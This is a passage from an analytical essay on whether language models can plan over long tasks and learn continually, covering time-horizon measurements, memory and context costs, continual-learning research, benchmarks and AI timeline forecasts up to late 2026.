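An employer would usually want a model to succeed more than half the time. Solving the formula for P = 0.8 gives a horizon of h/4^(1/b), and METR's original 2025 study found 80% horizons of roughly a fifth of the 50% ones. If the same ratio held for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its 80% horizon would be a little over three hours. Extending the curve to 99% would give less than five minutes. That last figure deserves little weight because the curve may fit poorly so far from the middle, but it shows how much shorter the tasks a model can be trusted to do unsupervised might be than those it can usually do.

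If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, as in LeCun's formula, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, so failure must depend on more than the length of the task. Models probably fail some short tasks because they lack a particular skill, and complete some long ones because the work is routine.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Even after the correction, the horizon has grown hugely in three years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors must quickly overwhelm a language model.

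METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond the data, and small changes in the assumptions can change the estimate a lot. The best models could therefore have a horizon of 20 hours or 100, and METR couldn't reliably determine which from its tests.

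Individual projects give some idea of what models can do beyond that limit. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians have known a proof since the 1990s, but translating it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, is so laborious that in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year community project to do it. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement".

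Formalizing the proof in Lean required keeping an enormous plan in order. But Claude was following a known proof, and Lean would reject any step that didn't work, so mistakes had little chance to build up unnoticed. One success also doesn't give a success rate, so it can't replace a measured time horizon.

### Untidy work

Models do much worse when the instructions are incomplete and no program can immediately flag their mistakes. OSWorld 2.0 is a harder successor to OSWorld, the computer-use test that Amodei cited. In June 2026, the reported rate of full completion on OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6%.

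Full completion is a strict standard. A system that handled each of twenty requirements correctly 92% of the time would complete only about 19% of tasks, so a system with a low score can still do most of the work correctly. Full completion is still the right measure for someone who wants to hand over the whole job, because finding the one mistake may take as long as doing the work.

Another difficulty in research is deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol.

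This result fits the Riemann proof fairly well. In both cases the models were very good at technical work, and in the successful case a person chose the direction. But two projects are a very small sample. A system that produced acceptable research half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The original authors may also have preferred work that resembled their own, and reviewers often reject papers written by people too.

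The survey by Akinrele and colleagues describes another weakness: models are often poor at revising beliefs. A test called Belief-R gives a model new information that should change an earlier conclusion. Many models either keep the conclusion when they should revise it or revise conclusions too readily. In a long project, a system that keeps relying on an assumption after receiving evidence that refutes it could do every later step correctly and still produce a useless result. The survey came out in August 2026 but relies on earlier studies, so newer models may do better.

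Evidence from later in the autumn is mostly informal. Mowshowitz quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said that Google's new Gemini models were "currently unbeatable" at running an experiment and presenting a useful analysis. She also valued their suggestions for what to explore next, some of which she hadn't thought of. That is close to the judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study seemed to lack. But her experiment, on whether models can write detective fiction, was a much smaller project than a research paper, and one enthusiastic user can't show how often the models' judgement is good.

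Mowshowitz also reported that Eli Tyre had asked a Claude model to estimate how long the software he had built over two months would have taken by earlier methods. It estimated at least 7,000 hours, compared with the 70 hours Tyre spent at the screen. Even if the estimate is several times too high, it suggests a large saving of time. But the 70 hours are important because Tyre could use them to notice when the work was going wrong and change the plan.

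### A test that could settle it

A harder puzzle or another mathematical proof probably wouldn't change many minds. Critics can say that the rules were explicit or that a program supplied the judgement the model lacked. If a model fails, its supporters can say they are waiting for the next one. A useful test would use long, untidy projects and set the standard for success in advance.

Suppose the two sides agreed on a hundred new projects, each about a month's work for a skilled person. Some could be unpublished research questions and others a small company's accounts, including Patel's example of chasing people for missing invoices. Halfway through each project, the examiners would take away a source of information or change what the client wanted. The system would have to notice and revise its plan without help. Specialists would then accept or reject each result without knowing whether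 a person or a machine had produced it. People would do a sample of the same projects to show how often the specialists reject competent human work.

If specialists accepted the system's work about as often as they accepted people's, it would be very hard to argue that language models can't plan, regardless of how they work internally. A system that passed by using a checker it had written itself should count too, since it would still be planning without human help. If the system succeeded only a fifth of the time, even though it could by then complete checkable tasks that take months, that would be strong evidence against Amodei's expectation that skill carries over to uncheckable work.

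If scores on untidy work rose from 20% to 60% between two generations of models, that would suggest such work is just a harder version of what the models already do. If scores barely moved while the same models kept setting records in mathematics, that would be much stronger evidence of a missing ability than the results from Apple's puzzles.

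## What tests show about memory and learning after training

Amodei expects a model with fixed weights to learn most jobs from a long enough context window. No published test seems to have given a model six months of one worker's experience, but we can estimate what such a test would cost.

### Six months in the context window

Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. A record of that work at 12,000 tokens an hour, roughly the pace of continuous speech, would be 12 million tokens long, at least six times the size of the context windows that companies commonly offer.

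For every token in the window, each layer of the network stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the network compares its current state with all the stored keys to find out which earlier tokens are relevant, then combines their values. Each layer makes several such comparisons in parallel, called heads. The storage needed for each token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × width of a head × bytes per number

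Meta's Llama models with 70 billion weights have 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128. At 2 bytes a number, they need 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, for each token. Twelve million tokens would therefore take about 4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 50 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The 4 terabytes would be for one user, whereas all the users share the weights, which take only about 140 gigabytes.

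The estimate depends heavily on the assumed pace. At Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour, six months would require less than 1 terabyte. Amodei's window of 100 million words would require about 44 terabytes.

Several methods reduce the storage needed. Storing each number in one byte halves it, with some loss of precision. DeepSeek's models store compressed data from which the network can recover the keys and values. The design DeepSeek introduced in 2024 stores 576 numbers per layer for each token, compared with 2,048 in the example above, which would reduce the total to about 1.1 terabytes. In Google's Gemma 3, five out of every six layers use only the last 1,024 tokens, so only the sixth must store the whole record. That would reduce 4 terabytes to about 0.65, or 0.33 with one-byte numbers. Other networks, such as Mamba, keep a fixed-size summary, so their storage never grows, but they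 must discard details to make room.

Sparse attention, in which the model uses only the most relevant tokens, reduces computation but not necessarily storage. A company could also save the data to disk between sessions and load it when the user returns, since a few terabytes of disk space are cheap. Cost is therefore a serious obstacle to giving everyone a six-month window, but probably not to giving one to an agent that does a well-paid job.

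The model also has to use what is in its context window. Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test at lengths of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at up to a million. In this test, a model must pick out the right one of eight similar items in a long text. The scores weaken the old complaint that models lose track of long texts. But a six-month record would be at least twelve times longer than these texts, and finding a passage is much easier than learning an editor's taste from thousands of passages.

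### Notes in current products

Products mostly rely on stored notes instead. In a common design, the software around the model (the harness) converts each note into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. When the user asks a question, the harness converts that too and retrieves the notes with the most similar vectors. Claude's memory of its users is a separate database of this general kind, according to Transformer.

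*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports that Claude Cowork and Codex, agents for office work and coding, have predefined routines for managing notes and reusable skills, within which the agent chooses what to keep.

Keeping notes avoids catastrophic forgetting, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes a "functional forgetting" that has the same effect for the user. As notes accumulate, an old one can rank so low in the search results that the harness never retrieves it. Outdated or contradictory notes can also make the agent's answers worse.

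*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, separates tests of recall from tests of learning from experience. Whether or not GPT-5's score of zero for memory was fair, current products can pass many recall tests. Tests of learning are much more relevant to Patel's argument.

### Games with hidden rules

An agent that gets better at a familiar task may only be recalling something from its training. To rule this out, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) invented 20 text games with strange rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. The agents had to discover the rules by playing each game five or ten times, while their weights stayed fixed.

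The researchers gave the same models different kinds of memory. Scores in the table are on a common scale across games. The gain is the average score on the last two or three attempts minus the average on the first two or three.

| What the agent kept between attempts | Kimi K3: average score | Kimi K3: gain | Claude Opus 5: average score | Claude Opus 5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
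| Full records of earlier attempts | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Lessons it wrote after each attempt | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| Whatever it chose to keep, using a coding agent's files and tools | 50.2 | +17.1 | 53.8 | +21.3 |

Both models improved only when they had memory, so a system with fixed weights can learn something new from experience, at least over ten attempts.

Li and colleagues conclude that full records can work better than summaries, as they did for Kimi K3, though Opus 5 did about equally well with either. Their example of a bad summary comes from a game about making gems. After one combination of ingredients failed, the agent's software wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked, and the agent followed that rule in later attempts. A full record would have shown that only one combination had failed.

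They also report that the best human players reached higher peak scores than any agent. Those players were the best of 21 to 30 students in each game, and their peaks averaged 84.3, compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. The top five players' peaks averaged only 75.1. So the agents were already better at these games than most of the students, though people tried more varied strategies and recovered more often from a bad attempt.

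In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same. Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points per attempt in versions of these games where nothing changed, and by 3.5 points in the changing versions. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement dropped more, from 4.9 points to 2.2. Some weaker agents remembered the position of the menu item that had worked and chose that position again after the menu changed. Opus 5 seems to have learned more of the rules.

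### Five assignments in the same job

*Continual Learning Exam* uses tasks that are closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote the 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old processor core design. The agent has to find out which later bug fixes matter, diagnose a faulty counter, add the fixes to the design, get it through a security review and write a notice for customers. The agents kept their memory from one task to the next, but their weights stayed fixed.

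The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 42% of the 600 assignments. When it could revise a failed assignment once after feedback, it completed 48% and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

These scores look worse than they are. An agent that fails one assignment can't attempt the rest of the task, so the remaining assignments count as failures too. A system that passed 76% of the assignments it attempted would score about 48%, even if it neither learned nor forgot anything. Assignments also have about 27 requirements on average, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. An AI system did the grading and agreed with people on about 97% of individual requirements, but a single wrong decision can fail good work.

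The test also doesn't show how much the agents learned. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring this would require a comparison with agents that start each task with their memory reset. Opus 5 might have done just as well without its memory of earlier tasks. The same six models averaged 28% in one harness and 17% in another, but harnesses differ in more than memory.

### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

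ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Systems score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people. Earlier in 2026 the best models could barely play, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's context management, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarised the conversation when it got long.

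OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but the later results for Astra come from ARC Prize, which runs the test.

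Astra's score in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With OpenAI's context management, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. For these games, keeping good records seems to matter more than thinking longer before each move.

Strands Agents, which makes a competing harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The company's own figure may not come from the same games, but it also suggests that a harness can raise a model's score.

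These results are good evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn unfamiliar rules within a game and then use them efficiently. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. The results also show that a model can seem forgetful only because its harness discarded the information it needed.

The game tests show very little about persistent memory, because the agent only has to remember the game it is playing. Nobody checked whether Astra played the fiftieth game better because of the first 49, or could still play the first one a month later. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed mechanics and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

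### Why new training erases old knowledge

The remaining approach is to change the weights. When a developer trains a network on new material, each step adjusts all the weights θ in the direction that reduces the error on that material:

θ ← θ − η∇L_new(θ)

Here L_new is the error on the new material, ∇L_new is how that error changes with each weight, and η is the step size. The formula has no term for error on the old material. Since the same weights store both, a step that helps with the new material can damage what the network learned from the old, and after many steps the network may lose the old ability completely.

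The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones so that training also penalises forgetting. Hou and colleagues describe a version that let models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learn from large amounts of new text with almost no loss. A company that still has its training data can therefore limit forgetting when it updates a model every few months, but doing this after every working day for millions of users is much harder.

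Another remedy, from DeepMind in 2017, is elastic weight consolidation. It estimates how important each weight is for the old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

F is a weight's importance, θ* is its old value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too high the network can't learn much, and if it is too low the network forgets. Nearly every method has this trade-off.

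Hou and colleagues also report that a model tends to forget less when it trains on answers it wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning, because the training changes its behaviour less. This is encouraging for Amodei because his methods rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

### Twenty invented facts

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to change what a network does. It freezes the original table of weights W and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

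W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The developer trains only B and A and can keep them separate or merge them into W.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to teach a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After each fact, they merged the change into the weights. They then asked questions that required the model to use the facts, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

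After training that repeated each fact in two fixed forms, the model answered only 1% of the questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. After training on 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences of the fact, it answered 46% correctly. When the original model had the fact in its prompt, about 91% of its answers reflected the fact, though this was judged by a more lenient standard.

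In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others. Surprisingly, how well it remembered the first fact depended on how they taught the later ones. When they used varied examples for the later facts, the model retained 44–48% accuracy on the first, however they had taught it. Accuracy fell to 8–9% when they taught the later facts by repetition, so repetition may do more damage to existing knowledge. Forcing each update to use different directions in the network from earlier ones, a popular idea for avoiding interference, made no clear difference.

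The model kept some trace of the facts it could no longer use. For facts on which it failed every question, the original statement kept a median of 69% of the boost in likelihood it had gained from training. So some of the forgetting may be a failure to use what is still there, which might be easier to fix.

The model was small, and O'Neill and colleagues did not mix old facts back into the training, so a large company could probably do better. But a new employee might learn twenty facts on the first morning, and a person often needs to hear a fact only once. Park considers this a basic difference between human memory and the gradual way networks learn.

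### Other ways to change the weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) tested whether a model could learn to write better training material for itself. The model read a passage and wrote material about it. The researchers trained a copy of the model on that material, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing material that led to better answers. Accuracy rose to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and slightly exceeded the result with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But the model still lost earlier knowledge as it made more updates.

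*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), by Lin and colleagues, describes a method that limits which weights can change. Their network includes a large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. To learn a new fact, the method finds the slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does, and trains only those. After the model learned new facts this way, its score on a set of general questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 71% with LoRA and by 89% when the researchers trained all the weights, although all three methods learned the new facts about equally well. The improvement is large, but the researchers tested a small model on question answering, which doesn't require a new skill.

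Google's Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that keeps learning while the main model's weights stay frozen. In simplified form, the memory M changes with each new piece of text x like this:

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ − β∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Surprising text makes the error ℓ large, so it changes the memory most. α controls how quickly old contents fade, and β controls how quickly the memory learns. The memory has a fixed size, so unlike a context window, it doesn't need more storage as the text gets longer.

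Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends this idea to parts of a network that change at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to the immediate context, while slow ones preserve stable knowledge. According to IBM, its prototype, Hope, did better than a standard network on tests of language, common sense and finding facts in long texts. The tested versions had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, and Google didn't test whether Hope could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such methods are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He noted that people still have to supply neatly prepared data.

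Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that a separate memory network moves forgetting to another part of the system, and that sparse updates can still cause it. They propose combining notes with weight updates. The agent would store new experience outside the model for immediate use, then replay the most useful parts at quiet times to train the model. This seems more promising than either method alone, but it is only a design, and nobody has shown that it works for months in a real job. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that replays experience from deployment while updating the weights, which is one part of such a design.

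### Whether any product does this

As of December 2026, no major AI company seems to have released a general assistant whose weights change as a customer uses it. Google lets business customers train LoRA adapters for its Gemini models, but that happens in a separate round of training. All 17 systems in *Continual Learning Exam*, including Claude Code and Codex, ran with fixed weights.

Some narrower systems do keep learning from their users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in September 2025 that it released new versions of the model that suggests a programmer's next edit throughout the day, each retrained using data on which suggestions people accepted. Social media recommendation systems also learn continually. In both cases the system makes one kind of prediction and gets clear feedback millions of times a day, whereas an assistant may never get feedback on whether its business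 advice was good.

The lack of products is only weak evidence that the methods don't work, because companies have other reasons to wait. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is "loss of certification", because customers and outside reviewers have tested a specific set of weights.

### When the problem would count as solved

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes giving the same series of tasks to two copies of an agent. One keeps its memory, and the examiners reset the other before each task. The value of what the first copy has learned by task t is the difference in their success rates:

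ΔPₜ = Pₜ(memory) − Pₜ(reset)

This method separates learning from what the model could already do. It works whether the agent keeps notes or changes its weights, so neither side of the dispute could object to it. Li and colleagues used a short version of it in their comparison with agents that kept nothing.

To give a convincing result, the series would have to last months and include work that is hard to explain in writing, such as choosing funny clips from an interview. New employees should do the same work to show how much people improve. A single run wouldn't be enough, because with 100 tasks at each stage and success rates near 50%, a gap of 14 points could be due to chance. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that studies of agents with fixed weights usually don't measure whether an agent succeeds reliably when it repeats a task.

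I would call the problem solved if the agent outperformed its reset copy by about as much as the employees improved, and could still do the early tasks at the end. The examiners would also have to repeat the developer's original safety tests, in case the agent lost some of its safety training while learning the job.

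## Dated forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Few of the people who predicted that models would soon reason, plan or remember said how to check their predictions. Grading those predictions therefore takes some judgement, especially the ones about memory.

| Who | When | What they expected | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joelle Pineau, Meta | April 2024 | Models that reason, plan and have memory (no date) | The best models reasoned and planned well, but memory still meant stored notes |
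| Brad Lightcap, OpenAI | April 2024 | Progress on reasoning in the next GPT | OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months later |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | 2024 | "Near-infinite memory", perhaps in 2025 | Microsoft's Copilot began to remember some facts about its users in 2025 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2025 | Memory as the big advance in GPT-6 | GPT-6 Astra handled long records well, but it is unclear how well it remembers users over months |
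| Sam Altman, OpenAI | December 2025 | "Infinite, perfect memory" as the next breakthrough | No sign of it |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | By early 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Agents learned from notes, but no major assistant seems to have learned in its weights |

Lightcap's forecast was the most accurate. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and two more reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*. None of them had GPT in its name, but that is a minor discrepancy. Lightcap presumably knew what OpenAI was already building, so his success is weak evidence that companies can forecast several years ahead.

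Pineau described work in progress and gave no deadline. According to Business Insider, Meta's executives hinted at similar progress in Llama 3, which was due within weeks. Llama 3.1, released that July, solved fewer than two-thirds of the small Blocksworld problems and kept nothing after a session. Pineau was right about the direction of the field, but Meta's next models fell well short of having all three abilities.

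At a Seattle conference in 2024, Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, called long-term memory one of the most important next steps for AI. Microsoft had released a new version of its Copilot assistant that week, which according to GeekWire retained nothing between sessions. In an interview with Times Techies the same year, he described prototypes with "near-infinite memory" that might launch as early as 2025. In April 2025, Microsoft gave Copilot a memory for users' preferences and personal details.

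So he was roughly right about the date, if we ignore "near-infinite". The hard part of memory is finding the right passage and using it well. Storage was never the main obstacle, since six months of work, at 12 million tokens, takes up only about 50 megabytes as plain text.

Altman's predictions have the same weakness. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* reports that soon after GPT-5 came out, he said memory would be the big breakthrough in GPT-6, which should remember a user's preferences, habits, ideologies and tone of voice. *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6* (Crouse, 2025) also reports that he promised a more adaptable and personal ChatGPT.

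That December, he told the *Big Technology Podcast* that the next big breakthrough on the way to superhuman AI would come when systems gain "infinite, perfect memory" (The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough*). The podcast's host, Kantrowitz (2025), confirms in *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future* that Altman discussed plans for deeper memory in ChatGPT. Astra's memory isn't perfect, since it still made mistakes when picking items out of texts of up to a million tokens, and even perfect recall would not be the same as learning.

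Douglas made the boldest prediction, because he named continual learning and gave a year. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces it to the *No Priors* podcast. According to Transformer, he also expected robotics to start working "much, much faster than people expect". At the end of May, Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) still described a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where AI is furthest behind people.

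The best evidence for Douglas's prediction is that Claude Opus 5 improved at the invented games, but nobody has shown an agent improving at a real job over months. With only weeks of 2026 left, the prediction looks wrong unless "satisfying" means something quite modest.

OpenAI released a reasoning model five months after Lightcap's remark, but about two years after Suleyman's interview, assistants still remember by looking things up. Amodei suggested that memory might turn out to be as easy as reasoning, and this difference makes that somewhat less likely.

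### Forecasting an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed forecasts. It counts its automated coder milestone as reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It counts the superhuman AI researcher milestone as reached when an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The last milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

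The AI Futures Project used to forecast when an automated coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. In August 2026, it wrote that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about how quickly the trend should speed up.

The group therefore added two other methods. The one it prefers starts from the speed-up, u, that AI gives a company's engineers. At u = 1 AI makes no difference, so the group assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

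u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is the speed-up today, t is the number of months from now and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The part of the speed-up above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

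The forecast date depends heavily on today's speed-up, which is hard to measure. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated it at a factor of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study found a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought selection effects had made these figures too low. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date until about spring 2030.

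The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys suggest that the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median for some of the heaviest Claude Code users and the second is an average from a later survey.

The other new method uses the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has risen about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The forecasters guess what that revenue would be when an automated coder arrives, then extend the relationship to that level.

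Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is only modest support for that date, because the same few people guessed the inputs to all three. Lifland had also seen results from the simple speed-up model before choosing his inputs for it.

In April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The group's August forecasts were slightly earlier still. His colleague Brendan Halstead was more cautious, giving the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

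### Measuring progress against AI 2027

The group also checks its own scenario, *AI 2027*, from April 2025, against reality. The scenario contains many numerical predictions, so the group can calculate how far each measure has moved as a percentage of the predicted change. A result of 100% would mean that AI was advancing exactly on schedule.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July, and their August update gave 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. They think that most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule, but that a prediction about China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026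 failed.

Until August, the scenario seemed to predict faster progress than was happening, but new evidence in November suggested that it had underestimated progress on one important measure.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

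Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Now all the authors thought such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

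This was a big change for Lifland in particular. During 2025, his median forecast for an AI that matches top experts had moved from 2031 to 2035.

The METR report also surprised other forecasters. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The group's own model did worse, giving less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the team's most aggressive.

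The updated forecast uses only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and its median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Those futures are a small and unusual share of the simulations, and the model that produced them had just made a large error. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, which seem more trustworthy because a reader can see how they were produced.

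Outsiders can't check much of the underlying evidence, because METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping Anthropic's competitors. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the 1.9-fold increase in the pace of progress. The employees may be overestimating, or research may depend on things that faster employees can't supply, such as chips for experiments.

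Mowshowitz, who found the METR report unsurprising, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. If nobody slows development down, he would still be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

AI Futures assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which may not hold, since Anthropic has already postponed its next pre-training run. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, it could be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or companies chose to slow down.

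### Panels, platforms and surveys

Larger groups of forecasters mostly give later dates, for milestones that are usually harder.

| Forecast | What would have to exist | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 |
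| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
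| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply | The same | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The even-odds date of 2050 applies only if that happens. That makes the overall chance by 2050 roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the unconditional even-odds date would be later than 2050.

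The panel answered in April and May, before Astra and the METR report. The institute has said recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, had about 1,800 forecasters on its first question and 1,900 on its second. The first is about a weakly general AI, which would have to pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on language puzzles and a school maths exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The second is about a system that would have to pass a harder Turing test and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A system that excelled at AI research but couldn't control a robot would fail, so the second date partly depends on expected progress in robotics.

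AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their median forecast for when AI could outperform humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey. The 2023 survey is now mainly useful as a record of what experts thought before reasoning models appeared.

None of these forecasts is directly about when models will have persistent memory or continual learning. The closest is the Metaculus question about *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the system must learn the game from less than 100 hours of play. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition probably also requires continual learning, since it is hard to see how a system could outperform top professionals in every office job without learning on the job. But continual learning would be only one of its many requirements.

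We have to rely on individuals for forecasts of when memory itself will arrive. Amodei saw a good chance of continual learning by early 2028, Kokotajlo gave it even odds by the end of 2028, and Patel gave even odds that AI would learn as easily as a person does by 2032. A forecasting panel could easily write a question comparing an agent with its reset copy.

### From 16 hours to a month

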